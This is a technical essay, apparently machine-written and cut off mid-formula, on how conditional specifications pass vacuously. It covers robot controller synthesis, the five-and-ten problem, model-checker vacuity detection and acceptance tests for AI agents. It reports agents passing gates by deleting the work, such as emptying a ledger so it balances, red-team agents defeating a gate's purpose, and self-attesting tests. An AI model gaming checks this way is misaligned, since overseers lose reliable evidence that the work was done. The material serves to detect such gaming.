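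Six of the student teams mentioned this fault. They often discovered it only by watching a controller misbehave, because the synthesizer had reported success. One team had assumed that the robot's engine trouble would end in the same step that the robot reached its starting square. But the environment moves before the robot at each step, so a robot that arrives with engine trouble has already broken the assumption. The team fixed the specification by allowing the repair to come one step later. Every team also found other bugs in specifications that had passed both the well-separation check and the realizability test.

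### A repair that goes wrong

A sensible-looking correction to one vacuous assumption can create an assumption that the robot can falsify. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, study robots whose actions can fail, as when a gripper drops an item. An environment that made every attempt fail would defeat any controller, so the engineer has to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. A first try is

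GF(try → X success)

The assumption that "if the robot tries, it succeeds" is true infinitely often doesn't help the controller, because it can hold even if every attempt fails. The conditional is vacuously true at any step where the robot isn't trying, and a robot that logs each failure before trying again has infinitely many such steps.

The natural repair is a flag, *pending*, that becomes true at the first attempt and stays true until one succeeds:

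GF(pending → X success)

Pauses between attempts no longer satisfy the assumption. But the robot decides whether to try again. If it fails once and never tries again, *pending* stays true forever, and no success can follow because success requires an attempt. The assumption is then false, so the controller no longer has to finish its task.

This happened in a simulated delivery. One of the controllers that slugs built could enter a three-state loop in which it kept trying to put an item down and never tried to move again. The loop counted as a win under the rules of the game, even though the controller could not finish the delivery from there.

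Conner and colleagues' preferred version puts the failures in the guarantee, as GF(goal ∨ failed attempt), and makes no assumption about success. The environment alone decides whether an attempt fails, so the controller can't satisfy the guarantee by making its own attempts fail. If failures eventually stop, the controller must reach the goal. If they continue forever, it doesn't have to, even if some attempts succeed in between. Only this version, without the flag, produced working controllers in all six of their comparisons under both encodings of the robot's actions.

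They also wrote a program that checks a finished controller for loops from which no path leads to the goal. Its running time is proportional to the size of the controller, and their largest controller had 677 states. Passing the check does not guarantee that a controller will reach the goal, because it can still repeat a loop forever even if the loop has an exit.

### Leaving the environment a chance

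Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumptions as they are and change which controllers count as acceptable. They require non-conflictingness, which means that at every point in every run, the environment still has some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. In the door example, whatever has happened so far, the staff must still be able to open the door again and again.

This requirement separates the second row of the door table from the third, because staff who lose interest in the door could still open it, while staff facing a robot that leans on it forever couldn't. The original formula doesn't distinguish these cases, just as the hospital's instruction doesn't distinguish a ward that is quiet on its own from one that the robot has made quiet.

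In this small example, an engineer could get the same effect by adding the guarantee GF ¬lean. But she would have to foresee the leaning trick, and a real robot may have many others. No LTL formula can express the requirement in general, because LTL describes one run at a time and the requirement concerns runs that could have happened but didn't.

In theory, the new algorithm needs only modestly more computation than standard GR(1) synthesis. It finds the winning states through four nested loops of successive approximation instead of three, and its worst-case time is still quadratic in the number of states. The method can also reject specifications that ordinary synthesis accepts, which would probably be useful to an engineer who wants to know about conflicts in them. If the robot had to keep the door shut for good as well as deliver parcels, a controller that leans on the door forever would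 satisfy the original conditional, but no non-conflicting controller would exist.

The requirement only ensures that the condition can still become true, though. A robot that leans on the door for 999 of every 1,000 steps leaves the staff one chance in each cycle, which is enough. If they take it and the robot delivers a parcel each time, the robot has met every requirement, even though it may obstruct other people who need the door.

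*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) describes "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when doing so would satisfy the specification. The paper also gives faster tests for finding specifications that allow a controller to do this.

### Five dollars or ten

The robot at the door has to do something to make its condition false, but an agent that reasons about its own choices can make a condition false just by choosing. If it takes one action, every conditional that begins "if I take the other action" has a false antecedent.

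*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Two short programs represent the situation. The agent's program, A, outputs 5 or 10. The universe's program, U, outputs the amount of money the agent gets, which equals A's output. The agent knows the code of both programs.

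The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The rule looks reasonable, since the agent takes the $5 only if it has proved that the $5 comes with more money. One would expect it to find no such proof. Three of the nine possible sentences recommend the $5, and the table compares them with the sentence that describes the situation as a person would see it:

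| If it takes 5, it gets | If it takes 10, it gets | True if the agent takes 5? | True if the agent takes 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | yes | no |
| 10 | 0 | no | no |
| 10 | 5 | no | no |
| 5 | 10 | yes | yes |

The problem is in the first row. If the agent takes the $5, the first half of the sentence is true because the agent gets $5. The second half, "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and it would be true with any other amount in place of 0. So the sentence, which implies that the agent should take the $5, is true exactly when the agent takes it.

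That alone doesn't show that the agent will follow it. The sentence is false if the agent takes the $10, and nothing so far rules that out. The agent needs a proof of the sentence, which Löb's theorem provides.

### A proof that makes itself true

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. In plain words, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", this is

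□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem is surprising because it implies that a consistent system can't prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, although this seems like a minimal claim about the system's own reliability. For example, let P be "0 = 1". If the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", then by the theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, and so it would be inconsistent.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

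1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent, which searches for long enough, finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It therefore gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, because it has the code of both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
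6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The mistake is in the decision rule, which uses "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" to predict what the agent would get by taking the $10. A material implication with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent, so it can't support that prediction. Searching longer doesn't help, because the agent takes the $5 only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

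The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent has to stop searching eventually. Andrew Critch proved a version for proofs of bounded length in 2016. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, though each is tempted not to. The program cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed length, that its opponent will. When the program plays a copy of itself, each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates. The bounded theorem shows that both find the proof and cooperate if the limit is large enough.

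A self-fulfilling proof isn't always harmful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses Löb's theorem to build several programs that cooperate reliably. In that game, the proved sentence correctly states what the players will do. But the agent with the two bills needs to know what would happen if it did something else, and it can't learn that from the sentence it proved.

An agent that accepts any proof about its own behaviour is even more vulnerable. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that takes an action whenever it has a proof that it will take that action. For such an agent, "if it is provable that I take this action, then I take it" is true by design, so Löb's theorem gives a proof that the agent takes the action. An adversary could use this to steer the agent toward an action the adversary chooses.

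### Searching in a better order

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent looks only for reasons to take the $5 and takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of the form above, starting with the shortest, and take whichever bill the first proof favours. This agent takes the $10, because the universe's code gives a very short proof that taking the $5 bill brings $5 and taking the $10 bill brings $10.

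That success depends on the universe being simple. Suppose U were a long and complicated program with the same outputs. The honest proof would have to include all the complications, but the spurious proof could omit most of them, since its second half needs only the fact that the agent doesn't take the $10. As the universe becomes harder to predict, the spurious proof hardly grows, and eventually it becomes the shorter one.

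Tsvi Benson-Tilsen analysed agents of this type in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014). UDT is updateless decision theory, which inspired several of these proof-searching agents. He gives an algorithm that predicts what such an agent will do when its search order is simple and the agent knows that order. For the simple agents he considers, he concludes that no search order guarantees the best choice unless the agent is also built to act against proofs about its own behaviour.

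### Defying the proof

The defiant agent follows an extra rule called "playing chicken with the universe". It first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. The idea developed in blog posts, and LessWrong's *ambient decision theory* lists one by Vladimir Slepnev on protection from spurious counterfactuals.

To see why it works, suppose again that P is provable. The formal system can then also prove that taking the $10 brings nothing. From the universe's code, it can prove that taking the $10 brings $10. An agent that takes the $10 can't get both amounts, so the system can prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent finds this proof and, because of the extra rule, takes the $10, which makes P false. A formal system that proves only true sentences therefore can't prove P, so step 2 of the earlier argument fails.

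The rule prevents the agent from proving that it won't take a particular action, so conditionals about that action don't become provable merely because the agent won't take it. Non-conflictingness similarly requires that the assumption about the staff at the door remain satisfiable.

One objection is that the first search must be long enough to find the proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is a little longer than the proof of P. Another is that the agent must be ready to do terrible things. If a faulty axiom lets it prove that it will never walk off a roof, it walks off the roof. This can't happen if the axioms are sound, but the agent's safety then depends on those axioms.

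Reasoning with probabilities creates another difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't compute how much money to expect from taking it, because the formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left at a fork and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be insane at the time, and if it keeps turning left for that reason alone, it never compares the two paths.

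A learning agent can get better information by occasionally trying each action at moments it can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule close to playing chicken, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. But an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Their example is an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. One unpredictable theft might go unpunished, and the applicant could learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though an applicant with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

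### Asking what would happen

The most direct reply is to replace material implication with a counterfactual conditional, which expresses what the agent would get if it were to take the $10. On the usual account, "if p were true, q would be" holds if q is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which p is true. The conditional duties discussed earlier had a similar structure, but with worlds ranked by goodness instead of likeness. A false antecedent does not make a counterfactual true, so "if I were to take the $10, I would get nothing" should be false.

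But the agent is a fixed program, so its output is a matter of logic. If it outputs 5, there is no possible world in which the same code outputs 10, just as there is none in which 7 is even. To consider outputting 10, the agent would have to reason about a logically impossible situation, which Demski and Garrabrant call a counterlogical. They point out that most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle counterlogicals. On the usual account, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is again vacuously true.

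*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* offers provability as a framework for counterfactual reasoning, in which an agent considers what it can prove follows from each action. This works well for the paper's cooperating programs. But provable conditionals also misled the agent with the two bills, so provability alone doesn't distinguish genuine conditionals from spurious ones.

One could also change the logic so that Löb's theorem fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three conditions and the ability to form self-referential sentences. For provability, the conditions are that the system can combine provable statements to reach provable conclusions, that anything provable is provably provable, and that whatever the system proves counts as provable. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the corresponding conditions, and they become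 inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences. The paper constructs two logics that avoid the problem. An agent that searches for proofs in ordinary arithmetic can't avoid the theorem this way, because provability in arithmetic satisfies all three conditions.

People have no trouble taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future machines to fail this way either. They study the problem because it shows that nobody has a satisfactory account of what it means to compare actions when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. An outside observer of the two programs can delete A from the universe, put 5 and then 10 in its place, and see that 10 is better. This requires knowing which part of the universe is the agent. If the universe contains a second copy of the agent's code, the observer also has to decide whether to replace one copy or both, and which action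 looks best can depend on that decision.

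## How model checkers test whether a passing formula passed for a reason

The agent with the two bills relied on a conditional because it was true, but it was true regardless of its "then" part. Engineers who verify chips and protocols run the same risk, but they can detect it. A model checker is a program that takes a finite model of a system and a formula in temporal logic, and searches every state the system can reach. It either reports that every run satisfies the formula or gives a counterexample, which is a run that violates it.

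A model checker normally reports a pass without an explanation. But because the search is automatic, an engineer can change the formula and run the checker again. If a far more demanding formula also passes, the original probably didn't pass for the reason its author had in mind. Vacuity detection is a systematic way to run this test.

### Replacing one part at a time

On the standard definition, a part of a formula does not affect the formula in a given system if replacing that part with anything else would not change the verdict. A passing formula holds vacuously if it has such a part.

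"Anything" covers infinitely many replacements, but for a part that occurs only once, one replacement is enough because the part has a polarity. Its polarity is positive if making it true can only help the whole formula to hold, and negative if making it true can only hinder it. A part is positive if an even number of negations govern it, and negative if the number is odd. Since p → q is equivalent to ¬p ∨ q, an antecedent has one hidden negation. In G(call → F come), F come is therefore positive and call is negative.

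Replacing a positive part with "false", or a negative part with "true", makes the formula hardest to satisfy. If the formula still holds after that replacement, it would hold after any other.

A model of the silent ward has three states, in which the robot is at its dock, in the corridor or at the bedside. From the dock it goes to the corridor, from the corridor it goes either to the dock or to the bedside, and from the bedside it returns to the corridor. Nobody calls in any of these states. A second model adds a fourth state, in which the robot is in the corridor and a patient is calling. The robot can enter this state only from the dock, and it always goes to the bedside next.

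| Replacement | Resulting formula | Silent ward | Ward with calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | G(call → F come) | holds | holds |
| "false" for F come | G ¬call | holds | fails |
| "true" for call | GF come | fails | fails |

On the silent ward, G ¬call holds, so F come did not affect the result and the original formula held vacuously. Replacing only come with false would give the same result, because F false is never true. The last row shows that call did matter. The robot may shuttle between the dock and the corridor forever, so the original formula holds only because there are no calls. On the ward with calls, both changed formulas fail, so both parts affect the result.

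The failures are useful in themselves, because each comes with a counterexample. For G ¬call, it is a run that contains a call, and since the original formula holds, the robot answers that call. Engineers call such a run a witness. Ideally, every part of the formula matters in the same run, which means that the run satisfies the original formula and violates both changed ones:

G(call → F come) ∧ F call ∧ FG ¬come

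An ordinary model checker can find this run. The engineer asks it to verify that no run satisfies the formula above, and the counterexample is the witness. The method comes from a 1999 paper by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. *LASA*, a 2025 paper on chip verification by Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, restates their theorems. On the ward with calls, the checker might return a run that a nurse can follow without knowing temporal logic. The robot leaves its dock, a patient calls, the robot goes to the bedside, and from then on it shuttles between the corridor and the dock while nobody calls.

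She should read it with some suspicion, though, because a robot that answers the first call and then disables the button also produces a run of this kind. One call in one possible run is enough to make the formula non-vacuous, even if the robot disables the button afterwards. The test also doesn't distinguish a ward where nobody needs to call from one where patients can't call, and it doesn't detect a missing deadline.

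Some formulas hold vacuously in every system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls these inherently vacuous, and an engineer can look for them before any system exists. When the system is a learned policy, the question is whether the formula holds vacuously on the policy's runs.

### One specification in five

Beatty and Bryant's antecedent failure covered formulas of the form "always, if p then q". In 1997, Ilan Beer and three colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa extended the idea to other temporal formulas. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* quotes them as reporting that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

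The environment is the part of the model that supplies the inputs. If an engineer constrains the inputs so tightly that no request can arrive, every rule about requests passes. If the constraints leave no run at all, even G false passes. This is the model-checking version of contradictory assumptions. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) treats vacuity detection as a way to find modelling errors, which can remain even when a formula passes.

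IBM's method was fast because it made only one replacement per formula. It accepted only formulas in which at most one side of each "and", "or" or "if" counts as interesting, and it replaced the smallest interesting part with "false". The second check was often trivial. Kupferman and Vardi lifted the restriction two years later. Their method works for CTL\*, a logic that includes LTL and can also express that something happens on some run or on every run. It examines every part of the formula, so a formula with ten parts needs up to ten extra checks, and the total work can grow with the square of the formula's length.

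Purandare and Somenzi showed in 2002 that the extra computation is usually much smaller in practice. They replaced only single propositions, the smallest parts of each formula. This still catches every vacuous pass. Replacing a larger part is at least as demanding as replacing a proposition inside it, so if every small replacement makes the formula fail, every larger one does too.

Their algorithm then checks the formula and all its variants in a single pass, from the propositions up to the whole formula. For each variant, polarity determines whether the states that satisfy it are a subset or a superset of those that satisfy the original. The algorithm uses the result of one computation as a starting point for another, and it skips variants that turn out to be identical. The worst case is still quadratic, but on 588 formulas for 88 models, the thorough check usually took about as long as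 plain model checking, and occasionally less.

| | IBM's method | Every proposition replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas tested | 411 | 588 |
| Formulas that passed vacuously | 34 | 100 |
| Models with a vacuous pass | 8 | 35 |

Of the 588 formulas, 470 passed, and about 21% of those passed vacuously. That is close to IBM's figure, but partly by coincidence, because the collection included old examples such as tic-tac-toe and IBM's own method found far fewer vacuous passes in it. Some of that difference arose because IBM's method could handle only 411 of the formulas. The vacuous passes were also unevenly spread. The 588 formulas produced 2,880 variants, of which 547 passed, and six of the 88 models account for more than two-thirds of the passing variants.

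Purandare and Somenzi also suggest strengthening formulas in other ways. If a system satisfies "after every p, it is possible to reach q", an engineer could check whether it also satisfies "after every p, the system is certain to reach q". If it does, the original formula was needlessly weak, even though every part of it affected the result. When a formula fails, the engineer can try a weaker one instead. For example, if "q is certain" fails, it helps to know whether q is even possible.

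### When a part occurs twice

Polarity settles the matter only if it is the same everywhere the part occurs. Consider a rule in CTL, the branching-time logic in which Purandare and Somenzi's formulas are written:

AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p)

AX p means that p holds at the next step whatever the system does. The whole formula therefore means that in every state, the next value of p is already settled. If p stands for "a patient is calling", then whether a patient will be calling is always settled one step ahead.

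Here p occurs once positively and once negatively, so neither "true" nor "false" is the most demanding replacement. Putting "true" in both places makes the first half hold in any system, and putting "false" in both places does the same for the second half. Someone who tried only these two values would conclude that p never affects the formula, even though the formula is about nothing else. According to the theorems that Ankireddy and colleagues restate, deciding whether a repeated part affects a CTL formula is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

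A more basic problem than running time is that it is no longer clear what "anything" should mean in "we could put anything in its place". Researchers have given several answers, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* compares.

- Syntactic vacuity, which follows the IBM definition, allows any formula that one can write in the same logic.
- Trace vacuity, which Roy Armoni and colleagues proposed in 2003, allows any pattern of true and false along a run, whether or not a formula describes it.
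- Bisimulation vacuity, the paper's own proposal, allows any pattern of true and false in any system that behaves in the same way as the original.

A system with a single state that leads back to itself is enough to make them disagree:

| Formula | Syntactic | Trace | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG(p → AX p) | vacuous in p | not vacuous | not vacuous |
| AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p) | vacuous in p | vacuous in p | not vacuous |

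The formula AG(p → AX p) means that once p holds, it keeps holding. In a system with one state, any formula that replaces p is either always true or always false, so AG(p → AX p) still passes. But it fails if p alternates between true and false along the run, so p does matter under the other two definitions.

No pattern of p along the run can make AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p) fail, because each moment has exactly one next moment, and p is either true or false there. But we can split the state into two identical copies, so that the next step can lead to either. Nobody watching the system could detect this change. If we then make p true in one copy and false in the other, the next value of p is no longer settled and the formula fails.

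The argument for the stricter definitions is that whether a formula passes vacuously shouldn't depend on irrelevant things. If someone adds an unconnected lamp to the one-state system, and the lamp may or may not be lit at each step, the syntactic verdict on AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p) changes to "not vacuous", because "the lamp is lit" is now an available replacement that makes the formula fail. Extending the language can have the same effect. One LTL formula is syntactically vacuous in a certain system until an operator for "in the previous state" is added to the language, even though the formula and the system stay the same.

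A stricter definition can take longer to check. In general, detecting bisimulation vacuity takes exponential time for CTL and doubly exponential time for CTL\*. But for formulas that concern only what happens on all runs, including every LTL formula, checking for a vacuous pass reduces to ordinary model checking. The trace and bisimulation definitions agree on LTL, and all three definitions agree for a part that occurs only once. The hospital's instruction mentions calls once and visits once, so the choice of definition doesn't affect it. The choice would matter for G(docked → X docked), "once docked, stay docked", because docked appears twice.

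### Vacuous passes that nobody minds

Engineers who used later tools disagreed with the IBM group's claim that vacuous passes always reveal a real problem. Purandare and Somenzi's case studies suggest a reason for the disagreement.

Purandare and Somenzi studied a circuit that multiplies floating-point numbers in three clock cycles. One of its rules required the output to be valid whenever an operation starts and both inputs are valid. IBM's method reported no problem with the circuit's rules, because their conditions do arise in the first cycle. Replacing each proposition separately gave 24 variants of this rule, and 20 of them passed. By examining these variants, Purandare and Somenzi found that the environment never assigned a value to one of the circuit's inputs, and that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was always valid, so the rule's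 condition was redundant.

In another study, the thorough check found no error in a circuit that averages the smallest and largest numbers in a stream. It did show that the circuit satisfied a stronger property than anyone had written down, which an engineer could add to the specification.

The third case was a harmless redundancy. In a standard puzzle about concurrent programs, philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and no two neighbours may hold the same chopstick. The specification described each philosopher as holding the left chopstick, the right one, both or neither. If two yes-or-no variables represent these four possibilities, part of the specification is redundant, and the check reports it. But the shorter formula is equivalent to the original, and switching to it might mean rewriting much of the model. Purandare and Somenzi considered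 such reports acceptable because most of the vacuous passes they found led to better verification.

In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) expressed more reservations about vacuity checking. They cite studies in which engineers did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem, and they point out that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results that don't interest her. Shoham Ben-David also co-wrote the 1997 IBM paper. Her later view may still be compatible with that paper, because IBM's original method made a single drastic replacement, which mostly catches conditions that never arise, while the later methods also report redundant wording.

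Ben-David and colleagues propose to look only for what they call temporal antecedent failure, which extends Beatty and Bryant's idea to conditions that unfold over time. For example, a hospital might require that if a patient calls and no nurse has answered one step later, the robot is at the bedside one step after that:

G(call → X(¬answered → X come))

Suppose patients do call, but a nurse on this ward always answers within one step. The antecedent call is often true, so checking call alone would reveal no problem. But the full condition is never met, so the robot never has to go anywhere.

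A model checker typically translates a formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the condition a run has met so far. In this example, no run of the ward reaches the automaton's stage at which a visit is due. Ben-David and colleagues detect vacuity from the automaton built for the original formula, without checking a series of changed formulas. They also compute an explanation of the vacuity. In their experiments, detection and explanation together added a negligible amount to the total running time.

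In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. Like the IBM group's evidence in 1997, this is the judgement of people who had verified many designs. It is more credible for the narrower notion, because a condition that never arises is harder to dismiss than a redundant word. But a check for the narrower notion would have missed the faults in the multiplier, where the condition did arise. Engineers who want few false alarms should probably run different checks from those who want to find every bug.

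For preferences, it is too strong to say that a vacuous pass "always indicates a problem", since an owner who tells a robot "if you break it, mend it" hopes that the robot never breaks anything. Chip designers seldom meet this case, because they usually write a rule about requests expecting that requests will come. The check is still accurate and useful for the mending rule, because it shows that nothing in the model has exercised the rule. Before relying on the rule, the owner could test it on a separate model in which the robot does break a vase.

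### Hardware properties written by language models

Language models now write hardware properties in bulk, and nobody reads each one as carefully as engineers read their own. Ankireddy and colleagues built a system that generates security properties from a chip's documentation and code, translates them into chip designers' assertion language, and passes them to a commercial model checker. They argue that earlier similar systems often produced vacuous properties because none checked for vacuity.

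GPT-4o generated 450 properties for eight circuit designs. Ankireddy and colleagues counted 377 of these as relevant and correct, and their vacuity check removed 20 of those, or about 5%. For example, the check rejects the property that if a counter is above 1, its next value is one lower. The condition never arises if the counter is stuck at 0 or 1.

The 5% is not comparable with IBM's 20%, because no model checker produced it. The vacuity check uses a prompt to have the language model judge whether each property is vacuous according to nine theorems, most of them from Kupferman and Vardi's work. Only one theorem describes a test that can be applied to a property, which is to replace a part with "true" and "false" and compare the verdicts. Most of the others state how hard some problem is to compute, so a property of a counter can neither obey nor violate them. The prompt is also inconsistent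 with the paper, which treats a property as vacuous if it violates one of the theorems. Under the prompt, a property has to fail at least one vacuity condition to be non-vacuous.

Whether the counter is stuck depends on the circuit, so a language model's answer based on a summary is only a guess. Ankireddy and colleagues could have settled the question with the model checker they ran in the next step, by checking whether the counter ever exceeds 1. The rest of their system uses that tool, for instance to measure how much of each design the assertions cover, and it found five bugs in a deliberately faulty chip from a hacking competition. A wrong verdict on vacuity could have led them to discard a useful property or accept a meaningless pass.

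### Acceptance tests that an empty file can pass

An AI agent usually needs a test of whether it has finished its task. A test that only requires the agent to report success is worthless, so careful developers write a separate program to examine the result. That program is an executable specification, and it can pass vacuously too.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, borrow the term "vacuous" from model checking and apply it to gates, the tests that accept or reject an agent's work. They call a gate vacuous if it accepts the work when the files the agent was supposed to produce are missing or empty. An agent can pass such a gate on its first attempt by deleting everything.

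One of their own gates had this fault. The task was to repair accounts that didn't balance, and the gate required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. In an empty ledger, both totals are zero and "every transaction has a category" is vacuously true, so the easiest way to balance the accounts was to delete every transaction. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

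Reading the gate line by line would not have revealed the fault, because the rules it checked were correct. Debits should equal credits, and transactions should have categories. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same fault in 14 of their own software tests. Some put every check inside a loop over a list, so no checks ran if the list was empty. Others collected the faulty items and confirmed that the collection was empty, which looks like an unconditional check but also passes vacuously when there are no items to examine. Three of the 14 were security tests that still passed after someone had switched off the registration of the tools they were meant to guard. The team's first program to search for the fault recognised only one of its two forms.

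The repaired ledger gate lists the original transactions and requires that all of them are still present. This is stricter than requiring a non-empty ledger, which an agent could satisfy by keeping just one transaction that passes the check. In the same way, one happy survivor was enough to satisfy "every human is happy" with an existence clause. The gate's author has to decide how much should remain, because a gate that requires too much rejects good work.

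A second gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, failed in a subtler way. It read a list of known law reports, built a search pattern from the names on the list, and checked each citation that matched the pattern. An invented case from a series that wasn't on the list didn't match, so the gate found no citations, and therefore no invalid ones, and passed the document. Testing the gate on an empty document would not have exposed the mistake, because a document without citations should pass. This document contained a citation, but the set of citations the gate could recognise was empty.

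Bhardwaj and colleagues searched for such faults systematically by changing finished work that the gates had accepted, in known ways, and recording whether the gates detected the damage. Simple programs made 233 edits, of which 171 ruined the work and 62 were harmless. Five AI agents made 38 more. They saw the finished work and the purpose of each task, but not the gate, and they had to meet the literal requirement while defeating its purpose. Some kept a contract's required headings and negated the obligations underneath. Others deleted a faulty item instead of repairing it.

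The result was 47 defects in a corpus of 57 tasks, all from a catalogue that had passed review and shipped. That isn't a rate of 47 vacuous gates in 57, even though the paper calls all 47 vacuous:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted ruined work | 20 |
| Still accepted ruined work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Rejected good work | 2 |
| Reported a faulty result as a breakdown of the gate | 11 |

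Only the 34 cases in the first two rows are wrong acceptances, and the same gate may appear in more than one of them. Some of them don't involve emptiness. A gate that finds the required words inside a sentence denying the obligation is weak rather than vacuous, because the text is present but has the wrong meaning. The tasks also come from one team's catalogue. So the count shows that wrong acceptances are common enough to look for, but it doesn't give a rate for agents in general.

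The measurements also had a vacuity problem. At first, 84 of the 233 edited results came back as "the gate could not run". The analysis left these out of the total, so the error rate among the rest looked perfect. Another bug had silently dropped every task whose gate wasn't a simple command, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found the faulty ledger gate only after fixing that bug.

The repaired gates rejected all 209 ruined results. The researchers then damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, and the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of the new ruined results. The earlier perfect score had mostly measured how well the repairs fitted the edits that prompted them.

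Requiring that something exists doesn't help if the agent supplies the value that the test examines. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this separate fault self-attestation and found three cases in unrelated parts of their software. None of their edits could have revealed it, because they edited the agent's files and the faults were in the programs that read those files. The remedy is to base the test on something the agent can't set. For the hospital, that means a record of button presses that doesn't pass through the robot.

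## Reinforcement learning agents that satisfy a clause by avoiding it

The ledger gate tested an agent's work after the agent had finished. In reinforcement learning, the test also affects what the agent learns to do. The agent practises over many episodes, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. If a designer derives the reward from a temporal formula, the agent may learn to satisfy the formula in a way its author never considered.

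### From a formula to a reward

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest method. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and at the end the agent receives 1 if the run satisfied the formula and 0 if it didn't. The average reward is then the probability of satisfying the formula, so an agent that maximises its average reward also maximises that probability.

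This depends on the time limit. Without one, designers usually discount later rewards, say by a factor of 0.9 per step, and this can favour the wrong policy. In an example from the tutorial, an agent must eventually reach a certain place, and it earns 1 for every step it spends there. One action gets it there immediately half the time and otherwise never. A second always gets it there eventually, but may take a long time. If the second has a 1% chance of success per step, it is worth about 0.74, while the first is worth 4.5. The agent therefore chooses the first, although only the second is certain to satisfy the formula. For some formulas without a time limit, no discounted reward gives the right policy in every environment.

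Software usually checks whether a run satisfied the formula by translating the formula into an automaton. The automaton for G(act → F reset), the clause from Bacchiani's grid, needs only two states. It starts in "clear", moves to "owing" when the agent visits *act*, and returns to "clear" when the agent visits *reset*. A run passes if it ends in "clear". The learner has to see this state as well as its position on the grid, because the best move from a square may depend on whether it still owes a reset.

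Suppose the agent reaches the goal and avoids the holes in every case:

| Run | Automaton at the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| visits *act*, then *reset* | clear | 1 |
| never visits *act* | clear | 1 |
| visits *act*, never *reset* | owing | 0 |

The first two runs earn the same reward, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to choose one over the other.

A reward that arrives only at the end can be too rare to learn from, because an agent that moves at random may never satisfy the formula. Many designers therefore add shaping, which gives smaller rewards along the way. One safe form assigns every situation a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the agent's reward at each step. If "clear" has potential 1 and "owing" has potential 0, a visit to *act* subtracts 1 from the reward and the next visit to *reset* adds it back. Over a whole episode the intermediate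 terms cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one, so the agent can't gain reward by moving from "clear" to "owing" and back.

Bacchiani gives all accepting endings one potential and all rejecting endings a lower one. The expected reward is then c + k × (probability of satisfying the formula), where c and k are constants and k is positive. This kind of shaping can speed up learning without changing which policies are best.

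### Whether the clause mattered

Bacchiani's audit examines the policy after training. For each successful run, it asks whether the run would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. This is the polarity replacement that model checkers use, applied to the runs of a learned policy. On the grid, it turns the specification into

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

The path that avoids *act* satisfies this stronger formula, so its success does not depend on the reset clause. The success of the path through *act* and *reset* does depend on the clause, because that path violates the stronger formula.

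The conditional vacuity score of a policy is

V = 1 − P(the clause mattered, given that the run satisfied the formula)

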